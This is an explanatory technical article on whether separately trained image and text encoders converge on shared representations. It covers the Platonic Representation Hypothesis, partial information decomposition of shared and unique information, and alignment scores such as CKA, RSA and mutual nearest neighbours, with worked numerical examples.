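# Shared and unique information across modalities, and whether separately trained encoders converge on common representations

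## What does it mean for separately trained encoders to converge?

Representational convergence, in machine learning, is the tendency of separately trained neural networks to arrange the same items in similar ways. Researchers first looked for it among networks that all processed images. They now also study networks that process different kinds of data, asking, for example, whether a network trained only on pictures and another trained only on text represent the same things in similar ways. The answer helps show how much the choice of data affects what a network learns.

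A photograph shows a red apple on a kitchen table, and its caption reads "An apple from my grandmother's garden". The photograph and caption belong to different modalities, which are kinds of data such as images, text, audio or video. An encoder is a network that turns an input into a list of numbers, called the input's representation. The length of this list varies from encoder to encoder. For example, Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, compare an image encoder that produces 768 numbers with a text encoder that produces 384. A photograph and its caption make a pair, and a collection of such pairs is called paired data.

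Within one encoder, similar inputs tend to have similar representations. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) gives the example of a language model in which "dog" lies close to "pet" and "furry" and far from "molasses". Alignment is the degree to which two encoders place the same items in the same relations to one another. This meaning is unrelated to the other use of "alignment" in AI research, which refers to whether a system's goals match human values.

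Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the idea of convergence precise in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* by comparing two tables of similarities. Let xᵢ be a photograph and yᵢ its caption. The image encoder f turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and the text encoder g does the same for each caption. The first table holds the similarity of every two photographs, f(xᵢ)·f(xⱼ), where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The second holds g(yᵢ)·g(yⱼ) for the corresponding captions. Each table is a kernel, and alignment is the similarity of the two kernels. If the image encoder puts apples near oranges and far from bicycles, an aligned text encoder does so too. This method never compares a photograph's numbers with a caption's, and uses the pairs only to match the rows of one table to the rows of the other.

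*Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment* (Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways such agreement can arise. Explicit alignment results from a training objective that rewards it. In contrastive learning, the method used to train the image–text model CLIP, the objective pulls the representations of a photograph and its caption together and pushes those of mismatched photographs and captions apart. Implicit alignment arises between encoders trained separately, with no objective that rewards agreement, and paired data is used only afterwards to measure it. A high alignment score for CLIP mainly shows that its training worked, but a high score for separately trained encoders needs another explanation. The debate about convergence concerns what that explanation is and how widely it applies.

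### The same structure in different numbers

Two encoders can agree completely in structure while their raw numbers look unrelated. Suppose that each represents three photographs with two numbers apiece:

| Photograph | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | (4, 1) | (−1, 4) |
| Wolf | (3, 2) | (−2, 3) |
| Teapot | (−1, 3) | (−3, −1) |

Encoder B's points are encoder A's points after a quarter turn around the origin. The similarity of dog and wolf is 4×3 + 1×2 = 14 in A and (−1)×(−2) + 4×3 = 14 in B. Dog and teapot score −1 in both encoders, and wolf and teapot score 3 in both, so the kernels are identical. But comparing dog's vector in A directly with its vector in B gives 4×(−1) + 1×4 = 0, the same score as any two perpendicular vectors.

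Such turns are possible because a network's later layers can undo them. Murphy and Brostow (2026) explain in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* that if the numbers at some layer are multiplied by any invertible matrix M, and the inverse of M is built into the layers that follow, the numbers at that layer change but the network still computes exactly what it did before. In the simplest case, M only reorders the layer's units. But M can also stretch or shear the space, which changes the angles between items. Two networks could therefore do the same job equally well with different similarity structures, so a match between their structures needs explaining.

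Separately trained encoders of the same modality often learn roughly matching representations. In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) trained one small network several times to represent images of handwritten digits as two numbers each. The coordinates changed from run to run, but the distances between images stayed approximately the same. They also compared FastText and Word2Vec, two published sets of word representations trained on different bodies of English text. For about 20,000 shared words, the average cosine similarity between a word's two raw representations was 0.01, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. They then described each word by its similarities to 300 fixed anchor words, which stay the same when the whole space is rotated, and the average rose to 0.86. The overlap between the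 words' nearest neighbours was only 0.34 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even two encoders of English words give many words different close neighbours, so an imperfect match between text and image encoders may not be due to the difference in modality.

*Beyond the Readout* (2026) applies the same distinction to numbers that a network receives as either text or images. The network could use the same directions for a number in both modalities, or the same geometry in different coordinates. For pairs that shared an arithmetic operation, reusing directions unchanged across modalities recovered 53.2% of an intervention's effect, and adding a rotation and a change of scale raised this to 91.4%. Because a single network handles both modalities, this is not evidence about separate encoders, but it shows how much the answer can depend on which kind of sameness one tests for.

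### Early work on convergence

Experiments on this question in deep networks began with images. In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) joined the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another, a method that became known as model stitching. When the layers were joined directly, the hybrids misclassified more than 99% of images. With a learned linear layer in between, a hybrid joined after the first layer matched the original network's error of 43%. Hybrids joined at deeper layers did worse, especially when the two halves had learned from different data. At the fifth layer, the error was 50% if both halves had trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and 65% if the lower half had trained on photographs of places.

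Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four networks that differed only in their random starting values and looked for matching units. Some units had nearly perfect counterparts in another network, and others had none. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, later named the two extremes. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every successful network has its own incompatible internal representations, while in the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's line about happy families, all successful networks end up with roughly the same ones. Their results favoured the second scenario, because networks of the same architecture, one trained with labels and one without, could be stitched together with little loss of accuracy. Language researchers had meanwhile found, as Balestriero and LeCun recount, that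 a rotation can connect word representations trained separately on two languages, and that they could find this rotation without any translated pairs.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In May 2024, Huh and colleagues extended the Anna Karenina scenario across modalities. According to their Platonic Representation Hypothesis, networks trained with different objectives, data and modalities are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the world outside only by the shadows it casts on a wall. The networks are like the prisoners because they learn about the world only through data such as photographs and sentences, which correspond to the shadows.

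The hypothesis is that capable networks become more alike, and that what they come to share reflects the world behind the data, meaning the probabilities with which events occur together. The first claim could be true without the second. Networks that learn from one dataset could become more alike merely by picking up its quirks, as Quanta Magazine points out. Agreement between modalities is stronger evidence for the second claim because a quirk of a photograph collection is unlikely to recur in a body of text. Convergence also requires that alignment grow as networks improve. The main new evidence Huh and colleagues offered was a comparison in which stronger language models aligned more closely with vision models.

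Huh and colleagues proposed three hypotheses for why networks converge. The first concerns the number of tasks. Every task and training example rules out some representations, so fewer are good enough for a thousand tasks than for ten, and networks trained on many tasks have less room to differ. The second concerns capacity. If a best representation exists, small networks may be unable to express it and may learn different substitutes, while large networks are more likely to be able to express it. The third concerns simplicity. The first two hypotheses leave open the possibility that a very large network could reach the right answers in a needlessly complicated way. Huh and colleagues argue that deep networks tend towards simple solutions, and larger ones more strongly, so size should narrow the range of solutions instead of widening it.

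All three arguments explain why networks under the same pressures would develop similar representations, but none shows by itself that images and text exert the same pressures. The capacity argument, for instance, applies across training objectives only when their best solutions are similar. Huh and colleagues also suggest that some of the similarity may arise because AI researchers share tastes, aims and hardware, and so may keep building similar networks. They exempt narrow systems, such as one that only predicts protein structures, from their claim because such a system may do better with shortcuts than with a general representation of the world.

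To extend their argument from one modality to another, Huh and colleagues explicitly assume an idealised world in which every observation is a one-to-one function of an underlying event. Each event has exactly one photograph and one description, and no two events share either, so the photograph determines the description and vice versa. Events then occur together with the same frequencies in every modality, which allows Huh and colleagues to derive a common kernel for a certain family of encoders. In October 2026, Balestriero and LeCun proved an idealised version of the hypothesis for encoders that learn by matching two views of the same thing. Their basic result also requires that no two states of the world look alike in any modality. They relax this enough to let one scene have many photographs and captions, but each of these must still identify its scene, and they note that a real caption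 covers only part of a photograph.

### When the modalities carry different content

The apple and its caption break the one-to-one rule in both directions. The caption would suit a green apple equally well because it does not give the colour, and the photograph does not show whose garden the apple came from. Huh and colleagues use an apple to make the first point on their project page, and add that the text has to be descriptive enough. Their paper includes harder cases. Probably no wording can convey what watching a total solar eclipse is like, and no picture can convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They accept that two networks cannot reach the same representation from fundamentally different information, and suggest that the information the inputs share would then limit the alignment. They left open whether this limit matters in practice.

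Their critics think it matters a lot. Alexei Efros, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley who has advised three of the four, told Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia pictures and captions in their test contain very similar information by design, whereas much of what people encounter is hard to translate from one medium into another. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026), which Efros co-wrote, adds that real collections are many-to-many, since one image has many valid descriptions and one caption fits many images. The Wikipedia test set pairs each image with a single caption, so the data used to test the theory have the same one-to-one structure that the theory assumes.

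Tjandrasuwita and colleagues study this difference in content. They ask when and why implicit alignment emerges, and whether it reliably indicates good performance. Part of their motivation is that methods for aligning encoders explicitly keep proving useful, though nobody would need them if encoders aligned on their own as they grew. They infer that implicit alignment is either insufficient or not always beneficial. This inference is a little quick, because explicit training also gives both encoders the same coordinates. A search engine that matches captions to photographs needs shared coordinates, and even perfect agreement in structure would not supply them. Still, anyone who expects scale alone to align the modalities has to explain why explicit methods remain useful.

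Tjandrasuwita and colleagues propose that whether separately trained encoders align depends on two properties of the data. The first is how the information relevant to a task is divided between the modalities. It may be redundant, so that either modality provides it alone, or unique to one of them. The apple's photograph and caption are redundant for the task of naming the fruit, but the photograph has unique information for the task of telling its colour. The second property is heterogeneity, or how differently the modalities encode their content. Text and video are more heterogeneous than two languages are. The researchers expected alignment to emerge more easily when redundancy is high and heterogeneity is low. These properties can vary independently. A photograph and an exhaustive description of it have nearly the same content in very different forms, while two identical cameras facing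 opposite walls produce the same kind of data about different things. Low alignment between two encoders could therefore come from either low redundancy or high heterogeneity.

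## What counts as shared and as unique information?

In information theory, information is a reduction in uncertainty. The uncertainty about a label Y is its entropy, H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), measured in bits, where p(y) is the probability of each value of Y. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A binary label that equals 1 three times out of four is easier to guess, so its entropy is only 0.811 bits. The mutual information I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) measures how much seeing an input X reduces this uncertainty, where H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty that remains. If half of all apples are red and half are green, a clear photograph of an apple has 1 bit of information about its colour. The caption "An apple from my grandmother's garden" has none, unless the garden grows mostly one colour.

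Wen, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* that the mutual information between X and Y is the same in both directions and that recoding X reversibly does not change it. Processing X can lower it but never raise it, so an encoder's representation cannot hold more information about a label than the encoder's input does.

One way to estimate how much of two inputs' information about Y is the same is to add what each gives alone and subtract what they give together: I(X₁;Y) + I(X₂;Y) − I(X₁,X₂;Y). *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) explains that this formula yields the repeated information minus the information that appears only when the inputs are combined, so the result can be negative. For example, if Y is 1 exactly when two fair bits differ, neither bit alone gives any information about Y, but both together determine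 it, so the result is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 bit. A result of zero could mean that there is none of either kind of information, or equal amounts of both.

### Three equations and four unknowns

To keep these quantities apart, Williams and Beer proposed partial information decomposition. It splits the information that two inputs give about a label into four parts: redundancy R, which either input provides alone, uniqueness U₁ and U₂, which only one of them provides, and synergy S, which appears only when both are seen together. The parts must satisfy three equations:

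- I(X₁;Y) = R + U₁
- I(X₂;Y) = R + U₂
- I(X₁,X₂;Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

The left-hand sides can be calculated from the probabilities, but three equations cannot determine four unknowns. For example, adding 0.1 bits to both R and S and subtracting 0.1 bits from both U₁ and U₂ leaves every equation true. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo, 2026) shows that all solutions without negative parts lie on a single line segment, along which R and S increase by the same amount that U₁ and U₂ decrease. Selecting one solution requires another definition, usually of redundancy.

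For each value of the label, Williams and Beer's own definition takes the smaller of the two amounts of information that the inputs give about that value, and R is the average of these minima. Harder and colleagues objected in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) that this does not fully capture redundancy. Liardi, Down and colleagues recount Harder and colleagues' counterexample in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026). The inputs are two independent fair bits, and the label consists of both. Each input gives 1 bit about the label, and because the definition compares only the amounts of information, it yields R = 1 even though the inputs give different bits.

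Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying unique information*, started from uniqueness instead. Their idea is that unique information must be useful for some decision. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) explains it with a character called Alice, who sees only X₁ and has to prove that she has information that X₂ lacks. She can do so if there is some bet on Y from which she can expect to win more than a person who sees only X₂. Whether such a bet exists depends on how each input relates to Y, but not on how the inputs relate to each other. Bertschinger and colleagues therefore assume that the amount of unique information does not depend on the relation between the inputs either. They let that relation vary, keep everything else fixed, and take the smallest result:

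U₁ = min over q of I_q(X₁;Y|X₂)

Here q ranges over all joint distributions that have the same joint probabilities for X₁ and Y, and for X₂ and Y, as the real data. I_q(X₁;Y|X₂) is the information X₁ adds about Y when X₂ is already known. Once U₁ is known, the three equations give R, U₂ and S.

### Two labels made from fair bits

Let r, u₁ and u₂ be independent fair bits, and let X₁ = [r, u₁] and X₂ = [r, u₂]. Both inputs contain r, and each has one bit that the other lacks.

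Suppose the label is r OR u₁, which is 1 unless both bits are 0. Its entropy is 0.811 bits, and X₁ determines it, so I(X₁;Y) = 0.811. X₂ helps only through r. If r is 1, the label is 1. If r is 0, the label equals u₁, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so I(X₂;Y) = 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311. Both inputs together give 0.811 bits, no more than X₁ alone, so U₂ + S = 0. Neither part can be negative, so both are zero, which leaves R = 0.311 and U₁ = 0.5. Every decomposition without negative parts gives this answer. It also fits the everyday meaning of the words, because the redundancy comes from the bit the inputs have in common.

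If the label is u₁ OR u₂, each input alone gives 0.311 bits about it, and the two together give 0.811. The equations now allow any R from 0 to 0.311. With R = 0, each input has 0.311 bits of unique information and S is 0.189. With R = 0.311, neither input has unique information and S is 0.5.

Bertschinger and colleagues' measure gives R = 0.311. X₁ and X₂ relate to this label in exactly the same way, so neither is more useful than the other for betting on it. The minimum over q leads to the same result. Under one permitted q, u₁ and u₂ are always equal. Half the time both bits and the label are 1, and half the time both bits are 0 and the label is 0 or 1 with equal chance. Each bit relates to the label as before, but X₁ adds nothing to X₂, so U₁ = 0.

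| Label | I(X₁;Y) | I(X₂;Y) | I(X₁,X₂;Y) | R | U₁ | U₂ | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r OR u₁ | 0.811 | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0.311 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| u₁ OR u₂ | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0.311 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Redundancy is the same for both labels, but for u₁ OR u₂ it does not come from common content, because the bits u₁ and u₂ are independent and r does not affect the label. Suppose an airline cancels a flight if there is fog at the departure airport or a strike at the destination. A photograph shows the fog, and a news report mentions the strike. Both help predict whether the flight will leave, but the photograph does not help predict the strike. Liardi and colleagues call this mechanistic redundancy because it comes from how the label depends on the inputs, not from any correlation between them.

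Redundant information, as Bertschinger and colleagues measure it, does not guarantee that two encoders' representations align. Suppose one encoder keeps only u₁ and another keeps only u₂. Each has 0.311 bits of information about the label u₁ OR u₂, all of it redundant by that measure. Yet the encoders group the same items in unrelated ways, and their similarity tables agree no better than chance. In their synthetic task, Tjandrasuwita and colleagues count the features that determine the label instead of bits, and by their count this label has two unique features and no redundant ones.

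### Common content and heterogeneity

The content that two inputs have in common is their mutual information, I(X₁;X₂), which does not depend on the label. *Multimodal Fusion Interactions* (2023) describes it as the information one gains about one modality by observing the other. In the example, it is 1 bit, which comes from r. If the label is u₁ alone, the mutual information is still 1 bit, but the redundancy is zero because X₂ gives no information about u₁. Removing r from both inputs lowers the mutual information to zero but leaves the redundancy about u₁ OR u₂ at 0.311 bits. The redundancy between a photograph and its caption therefore depends on the question, even though the amount of content they have in common is fixed.

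Heterogeneity, the difference in how two modalities encode their content, is separate from shared and unique information. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues measure it in their synthetic data by passing the second modality through a reversible neural network and counting the network's layers. Because the network is reversible, its output contains the same information as its input. Zhao, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions*, prove that reversibly recoding each input separately leaves R, U₁, U₂ and S unchanged, so none of these measures can detect heterogeneity. Heterogeneity may still affect encoders, since a network of limited size may fail to undo a complicated transformation. The layer count cannot be applied to real photographs and captions because there is no known transformation between them.

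The proof covers only recoding within a modality, and recoding that mixes modalities can change the four parts. In an experiment in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) drew points from two overlapping clouds on a plane, used each point's cloud as its label, and treated the horizontal and vertical coordinates as two modalities. When the centres of the clouds lay on a diagonal, the coordinates had both redundancy and synergy. When they described the same points by an angle and a signed distance from the origin, the redundancy disappeared. Each new coordinate mixes both of the old ones, so this does not contradict the proof. The four parts therefore depend on how the information is divided between the inputs. Moving a film's subtitles from the video input to the text input, for example, could change all four parts without changing their total.

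### Requirements that cannot all hold

Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches to partial information decomposition and find no consensus on which is best, partly because several requirements that look reasonable on their own contradict each other.

The bits already used give an example of one such conflict. Suppose that redundancy is never negative, that two independent bits have no redundancy about a label that lists both, and that adding detail to a label never lowers redundancy. The list of u₁ and u₂ is more detailed than u₁ OR u₂, because the list determines the OR. The redundancy about u₁ OR u₂ must then be zero too, which rules out redundancy without common content. Bertschinger and colleagues' measure gives 0.311 bits for the OR and zero for the list, so it violates the requirement about detail. Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) confirm in *Reconsidering unique information*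 that the measure violates this requirement in general. Replacing the label "dog" with the name of the breed could therefore lower the measured redundancy between an unchanged photograph and its unchanged caption.

Another conflict arises with three inputs. Suppose two are independent fair bits, the third is 1 exactly when they differ, and the label lists all three. Any two of the inputs are independent and together determine the third, so the label has only 2 bits of entropy. Each input gives 1 bit of information about the label. If independent inputs cannot be redundant about a label that lists them, no two inputs share any of this information, and their contributions add up to 3 bits. This exceeds the label's entropy, so some part of the decomposition must be negative. Rauh and colleagues used this argument to show that the two-input measure cannot be extended to three inputs as Williams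 and Beer had intended. A study of images, text and audio therefore cannot simply add a third modality to the two-input calculation.

Liardi and colleagues report that critics also think Bertschinger and colleagues' measure overestimates redundancy with two inputs, because it introduces correlations that the data do not have. This happened when q made u₁ and u₂ equal. Van Santen and colleagues compare the measures on an AND gate, which becomes an OR gate if 0 and 1 are swapped. The redundancy is 0, 0.082 or 0.311 bits depending on the measure, and they consider both extremes defensible. But under every measure without negative parts, if one modality gives more information about the label than the other, at least the difference is unique to it. Whether the weaker modality also has unique information usually depends on the measure.

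### Estimating the parts from real data

Nobody knows the probabilities that these formulas require for real images and text. Liang and colleagues built two methods to estimate the parts using Bertschinger and colleagues' definition. The first, CVX, sorts each input into a limited number of bins or clusters and then finds the best q exactly. It can handle about 100 values per variable. The second, BATCH, is for larger and continuous data. A neural network estimates how likely each pairing of inputs is under each label, and a correction step adjusts the estimates to match the predictions of two classifiers, each trained on one modality. Repeating this over small batches of data gives an approximate q.

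The calculation is much easier for data with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Zhao and colleagues' method, Flow-PID, therefore trains reversible networks to bring the inputs and the label close to that form, then solves the Gaussian problem. Because the networks are reversible, the recoding loses no information, but the result is biased if the recoded data are still far from Gaussian.

On OR, AND and "exactly one" labels made from two bits, CVX and BATCH reproduce the exact values. Harder tests use labels computed from 50-number lists of hidden features, some common to both modalities and some specific to one. The table shows the estimate for the part that each dataset was built to contain, in bits:

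| Label depends on | Intended part | Reference value | CVX | BATCH | Flow-PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common features | R | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| Features only in X₁ | U₁ | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Features only in X₂ | U₂ | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Features of both kinds, combined | S | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

All three methods give the intended part the largest value, but all underestimate it, Flow-PID by the least. The reference values are themselves estimates, not exact solutions of the definition. The researchers estimated the total information from the accuracy of trained models and assigned it to the parts they had intended. In the last row, they assigned all of it to synergy because the label combines independent features from the two modalities. But the label u₁ OR u₂ also combines independent features, and it has redundancy under the definition these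 methods use. The 0.07 to 0.12 bits of redundancy they found in this dataset may therefore be partly correct. Larger inputs are a clearer problem. In a test with 256 numbers per modality, Flow-PID estimated the redundancy at 3.79, while a separate calculation gave 7.85. Many real encoders produce longer representations.

For real datasets, Liang and colleagues used human judgement as a reference. Three people rated each of 50 examples per dataset for redundancy, uniqueness and synergy, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to the same total as the estimates. The ratings and estimates had the same largest component in three of six datasets. Two of these consist of questions about images, and synergy made up 75% and 83% of their estimated totals, as one would expect when neither the question nor the image alone is enough to answer. In MOSEI, a collection of videos labelled for emotion, the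 estimated information was mostly unique to language, but the raters scored redundancy highest, at about 39% of the total. For humour and sarcasm, the raters hardly agreed about what was unique to language and what was synergy.

The remaining match was a dataset that pairs images of digits with recordings of the same digits read aloud. CVX estimated only 0.10 bits of redundancy, against 0.97 bits unique to the image, even though both modalities identify the digit. Redundancy cannot exceed the information in the weaker modality, and by the same estimates the audio features held just 0.13 bits about the digit in total. The raters, who could judge the recordings themselves, gave redundancy almost as much weight as the image's uniqueness. These estimates describe the features a researcher has extracted, which may hold far less information than the original recording.

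The estimates have some predictive value. When Liang and colleagues removed one modality from trained models, accuracy fell most in models whose predictions relied on that modality's unique information (correlation 0.8). Where there was little unique information, the drop correlated with synergy (0.73) but not with redundancy (0.01), as the definitions imply.

The absolute size of the estimates is less reliable. Zhao and colleagues applied Flow-PID to 10,000 images with yes/no questions and obtained R = 0.22, U₁ = 0.26, U₂ = 0 and S = 0.76. These add up to 1.24 bits, more than the maximum of 1 bit of entropy in a yes/no answer. Estimates from different methods can also differ on which part is largest. For the video and text of a humour dataset, the older methods gave synergy as the largest part, at 0.11 bits, while Flow-PID gave an estimated 0.03 bits of synergy and 1.19 bits unique to the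 text.

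## How is alignment between two encoders measured?

Alignment is how similarly two encoders represent the same items, whereas shared information is a property of the data alone. To measure alignment, a researcher passes the same n items through both encoders, for example n photographs through one and their n captions through the other. This gives two tables of numbers with one row per item, so the rows match. The columns do not match, and as the dog, wolf and teapot example showed, a simple rotation can make the tables look different even when the encoders agree completely.

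Neuroscientists had already faced this problem. *Representational maps in the brain* describes how Kriegeskorte and coworkers compared a visual area of the brain in humans and monkeys that viewed pictures of animate and inanimate objects. The human data came from brain scans and the monkey data from single neurons, so individual measurements could not be matched across species. The researchers instead measured how much the responses to each pair of pictures differed within each species, then compared those differences across species. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, took the same approach to neural networks by comparing their kernels.

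Every such score ignores some differences and counts others. Kornblith and colleagues argue that a score should ignore rotation and uniform scaling, but not every invertible linear map. Two networks that compute the same thing can differ by such a map, and the score would then count them as different. But they prove that a score that ignores all invertible linear maps cannot distinguish between representations that have at least as many numbers per item as there are items, because it gives them all the same value when each is compared with the same other representation. Representations this wide occur in practice. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) repeated the standard image–text test on 1,024 pairs, and the widest representations had eight times as many numbers per item as there were pairs.

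The three most common scores are easiest to compare on a small example. Suppose that three encoders represent each of five items by a single number:

| Item | Encoder A | Encoder B | Encoder C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Orange | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Ball | 4 | 15 | 4 |
| Dog | 9 | 12 | 54 |
| Wolf | 11 | 11 | 56 |

Encoder A puts the ball near the fruit because both are round. Encoder B puts it near the dog, which might chase it. Encoder C arranges the items as A does, but with the animals much farther from everything else.

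### Centred kernel alignment

Let X and Y be the two tables, each with one row per item, after subtracting every column's mean from that column. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. XᵀY has one entry for each combination of a column of X and a column of Y. The entry is far from zero if the two columns rise and fall together across the items, or if one rises as the other falls. Divided by n − 1, these entries are the covariances between the two encoders' features. The denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1. A feature of one encoder that has no counterpart in the other lowers the score, because it adds to the denominator but not to the numerator.

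Kornblith and colleagues show that the CKA formula compares kernels as well as columns. The numerator equals the sum, over all pairs of items i and j, of (xᵢ·xⱼ)(yᵢ·yⱼ), the product of the pair's similarities in the two representations. CKA is therefore high when pairs that are similar in one representation are also similar in the other. It equals 1 when the two centred kernels are the same up to a positive factor. Rotating or uniformly scaling either representation does not change it, but stretching one direction more than another usually does.

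When each representation is a single number, CKA is the squared correlation between the two columns. For encoders A and B, the sum of the products of the centred values is 91, and the sums of their squares are 94 and 174, so CKA = 91² / (94 × 174) = 0.51.

In Kornblith and colleagues' tests, CKA could identify the corresponding layers of networks trained from different random starting values, which earlier scores failed to do. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues use CKA for their synthetic data because the arbitrary rotations that different starting values produce don't change the score.

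### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), the method from neuroscience, starts with a list of the distances between all n(n − 1)/2 pairs of items in each representation. The score is usually the Spearman correlation between the two lists:

RSA(X, Y) = corr(rank(D_X), rank(D_Y))

Here D_X and D_Y are the lists of distances, and "rank" replaces each distance with its position when the list is sorted from smallest to largest. The score ranges from −1 to 1. Researchers can use other measures of dissimilarity, such as one minus the correlation between two items' representations, and the choice can affect the result.

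Five items have ten pairwise distances. The distances from the ball to the orange and to the apple are the third and fourth smallest in encoder A, but the second largest and the largest in encoder B. These two pairs are the main reason the RSA score between A and B is only 0.35.

RSA uses only the ranks of the distances, so changing the distances doesn't affect it if their order stays the same. Encoders A and C have their ten distances in the same order, so their RSA is 1, even though the dog is 5 units from the ball in A and 50 in C. CKA is sensitive to this difference but is still high, at 0.92.

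CKA can fall much further. Suppose a fourth encoder uses several numbers per item and places all five items almost equally far apart, with tiny differences that preserve A's order. Its RSA with A is still 1, but its CKA with A is about 1/√(n − 1), or 0.5. With 1,024 items on a line instead of five, it would be about 0.03. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result of this kind. Real image and text encoders, however, seem to differ in which items they place closer together, and no common rescaling of the distances would remove that difference. For 136 pairs of such encoders, Shi and colleagues first fitted a straight-line relation between the two sets of squared distances. Allowing any increasing curve instead explained at most about another 0.1% of the mismatch in the median pair.

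### Mutual nearest neighbours

Mutual kNN compares only each item's closest neighbours. Let N_X(i) be the set of the k items nearest to item i in one representation, leaving out i itself, and N_Y(i) the corresponding set in the other. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common:

mKNN(X, Y) = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

With k = 2, encoders A and B give these neighbours:

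| Item | Neighbours in A | Neighbours in B | In common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | orange, ball | orange, wolf | 1 |
| Orange | apple, ball | apple, wolf | 1 |
| Ball | orange, apple | dog, wolf | 0 |
| Dog | wolf, ball | wolf, ball | 2 |
| Wolf | dog, ball | dog, ball | 2 |

The encoders share 6 of 10 neighbours, so the score is 0.6. This is only 0.1 above the score expected if B's neighbours were random, since each of A's neighbours would then be among B's with probability k/(n − 1) = 2/4 = 0.5. The score runs from 0 to 1 and depends only on which items are in each neighbour set, not on their order or distances. Encoders A and C score 1 because their neighbour sets are identical.

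The next table compares the three scores. The last column gives the average score when the rows of one table are in random order.

| Score | A and B | A and C | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| RSA | 0.35 | 1 | 0 |
| Mutual kNN, k = 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 |

A value of 0.5 therefore means something different for each score. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues use CKA for synthetic data and mutual kNN for vision and language models, describing mutual kNN as a variation of CKA that needs less computation. Their two sets of results can show similar trends, but the sizes of the scores are not comparable.

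In the usual image–text test, with k = 10 and n = 1,024, the mutual kNN score expected by chance is just under 0.01. Koepke and colleagues obtained 0.135 for the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, which means the two models shared an average of 1.35 of each item's ten nearest neighbours, about fourteen times as many as expected by chance. The chance score does not depend on the encoders' width, whereas wider representations can inflate CKA.

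Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend of alignment, even between models of the same modality. They argue that CKA is too strict because the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. In a set of 1,024 items, CKA and RSA take into account each item's similarity to all 1,023 others, not just its 10 nearest neighbours. They also tested a score between CKA and mutual kNN, which applies CKA only to pairs that are among each other's k nearest neighbours in both models, and the trend became clearer as k decreased. Their argument is reasonable, but they settled on mutual kNN after CKA had shown little alignment, so their main result supports agreement about neighbours more than agreement about the whole arrangement.

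### How large is a neighbourhood?

The gallery is the set of items from which an encoder's nearest neighbours are drawn. Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of a gallery of 1,024 items but the closest 0.00007% of a gallery of 15 million, so the same number of neighbours, k, measures agreement on much finer detail in the larger gallery.

Suppose a gallery of 1,023 items covers 93 topics with 11 items each. Two encoders both keep each topic together and far from the others, but their arrangements within a topic are unrelated. In both encoders, each item's ten nearest neighbours are the other ten items on its topic, so mutual kNN with k = 10 is 1. If the gallery grows to 15 million items on the same 93 topics, about 161,000 per topic, the ten nearest neighbours still come from the right topic, but the encoders choose different ones, and the score falls to about 0.00006. If k also grows, to 150,000,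 the score is about 0.93. The encoders separate topics equally well in all three cases, but the score changes because it depends on how large k is relative to the number of items per topic.

Koepke and colleagues illustrate the same effect with a photograph of a car. In a small gallery, its nearest neighbour may be the same in both encoders because nothing closer is available. In a large one, the nearest neighbour in the vision encoder may be a car in the same pose, while in the language encoder it may be a caption about the same model of car. Both matches are sensible, but they count as a disagreement. The neighbours do become closer as the gallery grows. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the gallery from 1,024 to a million Wikipedia images, the average cosine similarity between an image and its nearest neighbour in DINOv2 rose from 0.80 to 0.91. For captions in OpenLLaMA, it rose from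 0.50 to 0.76.

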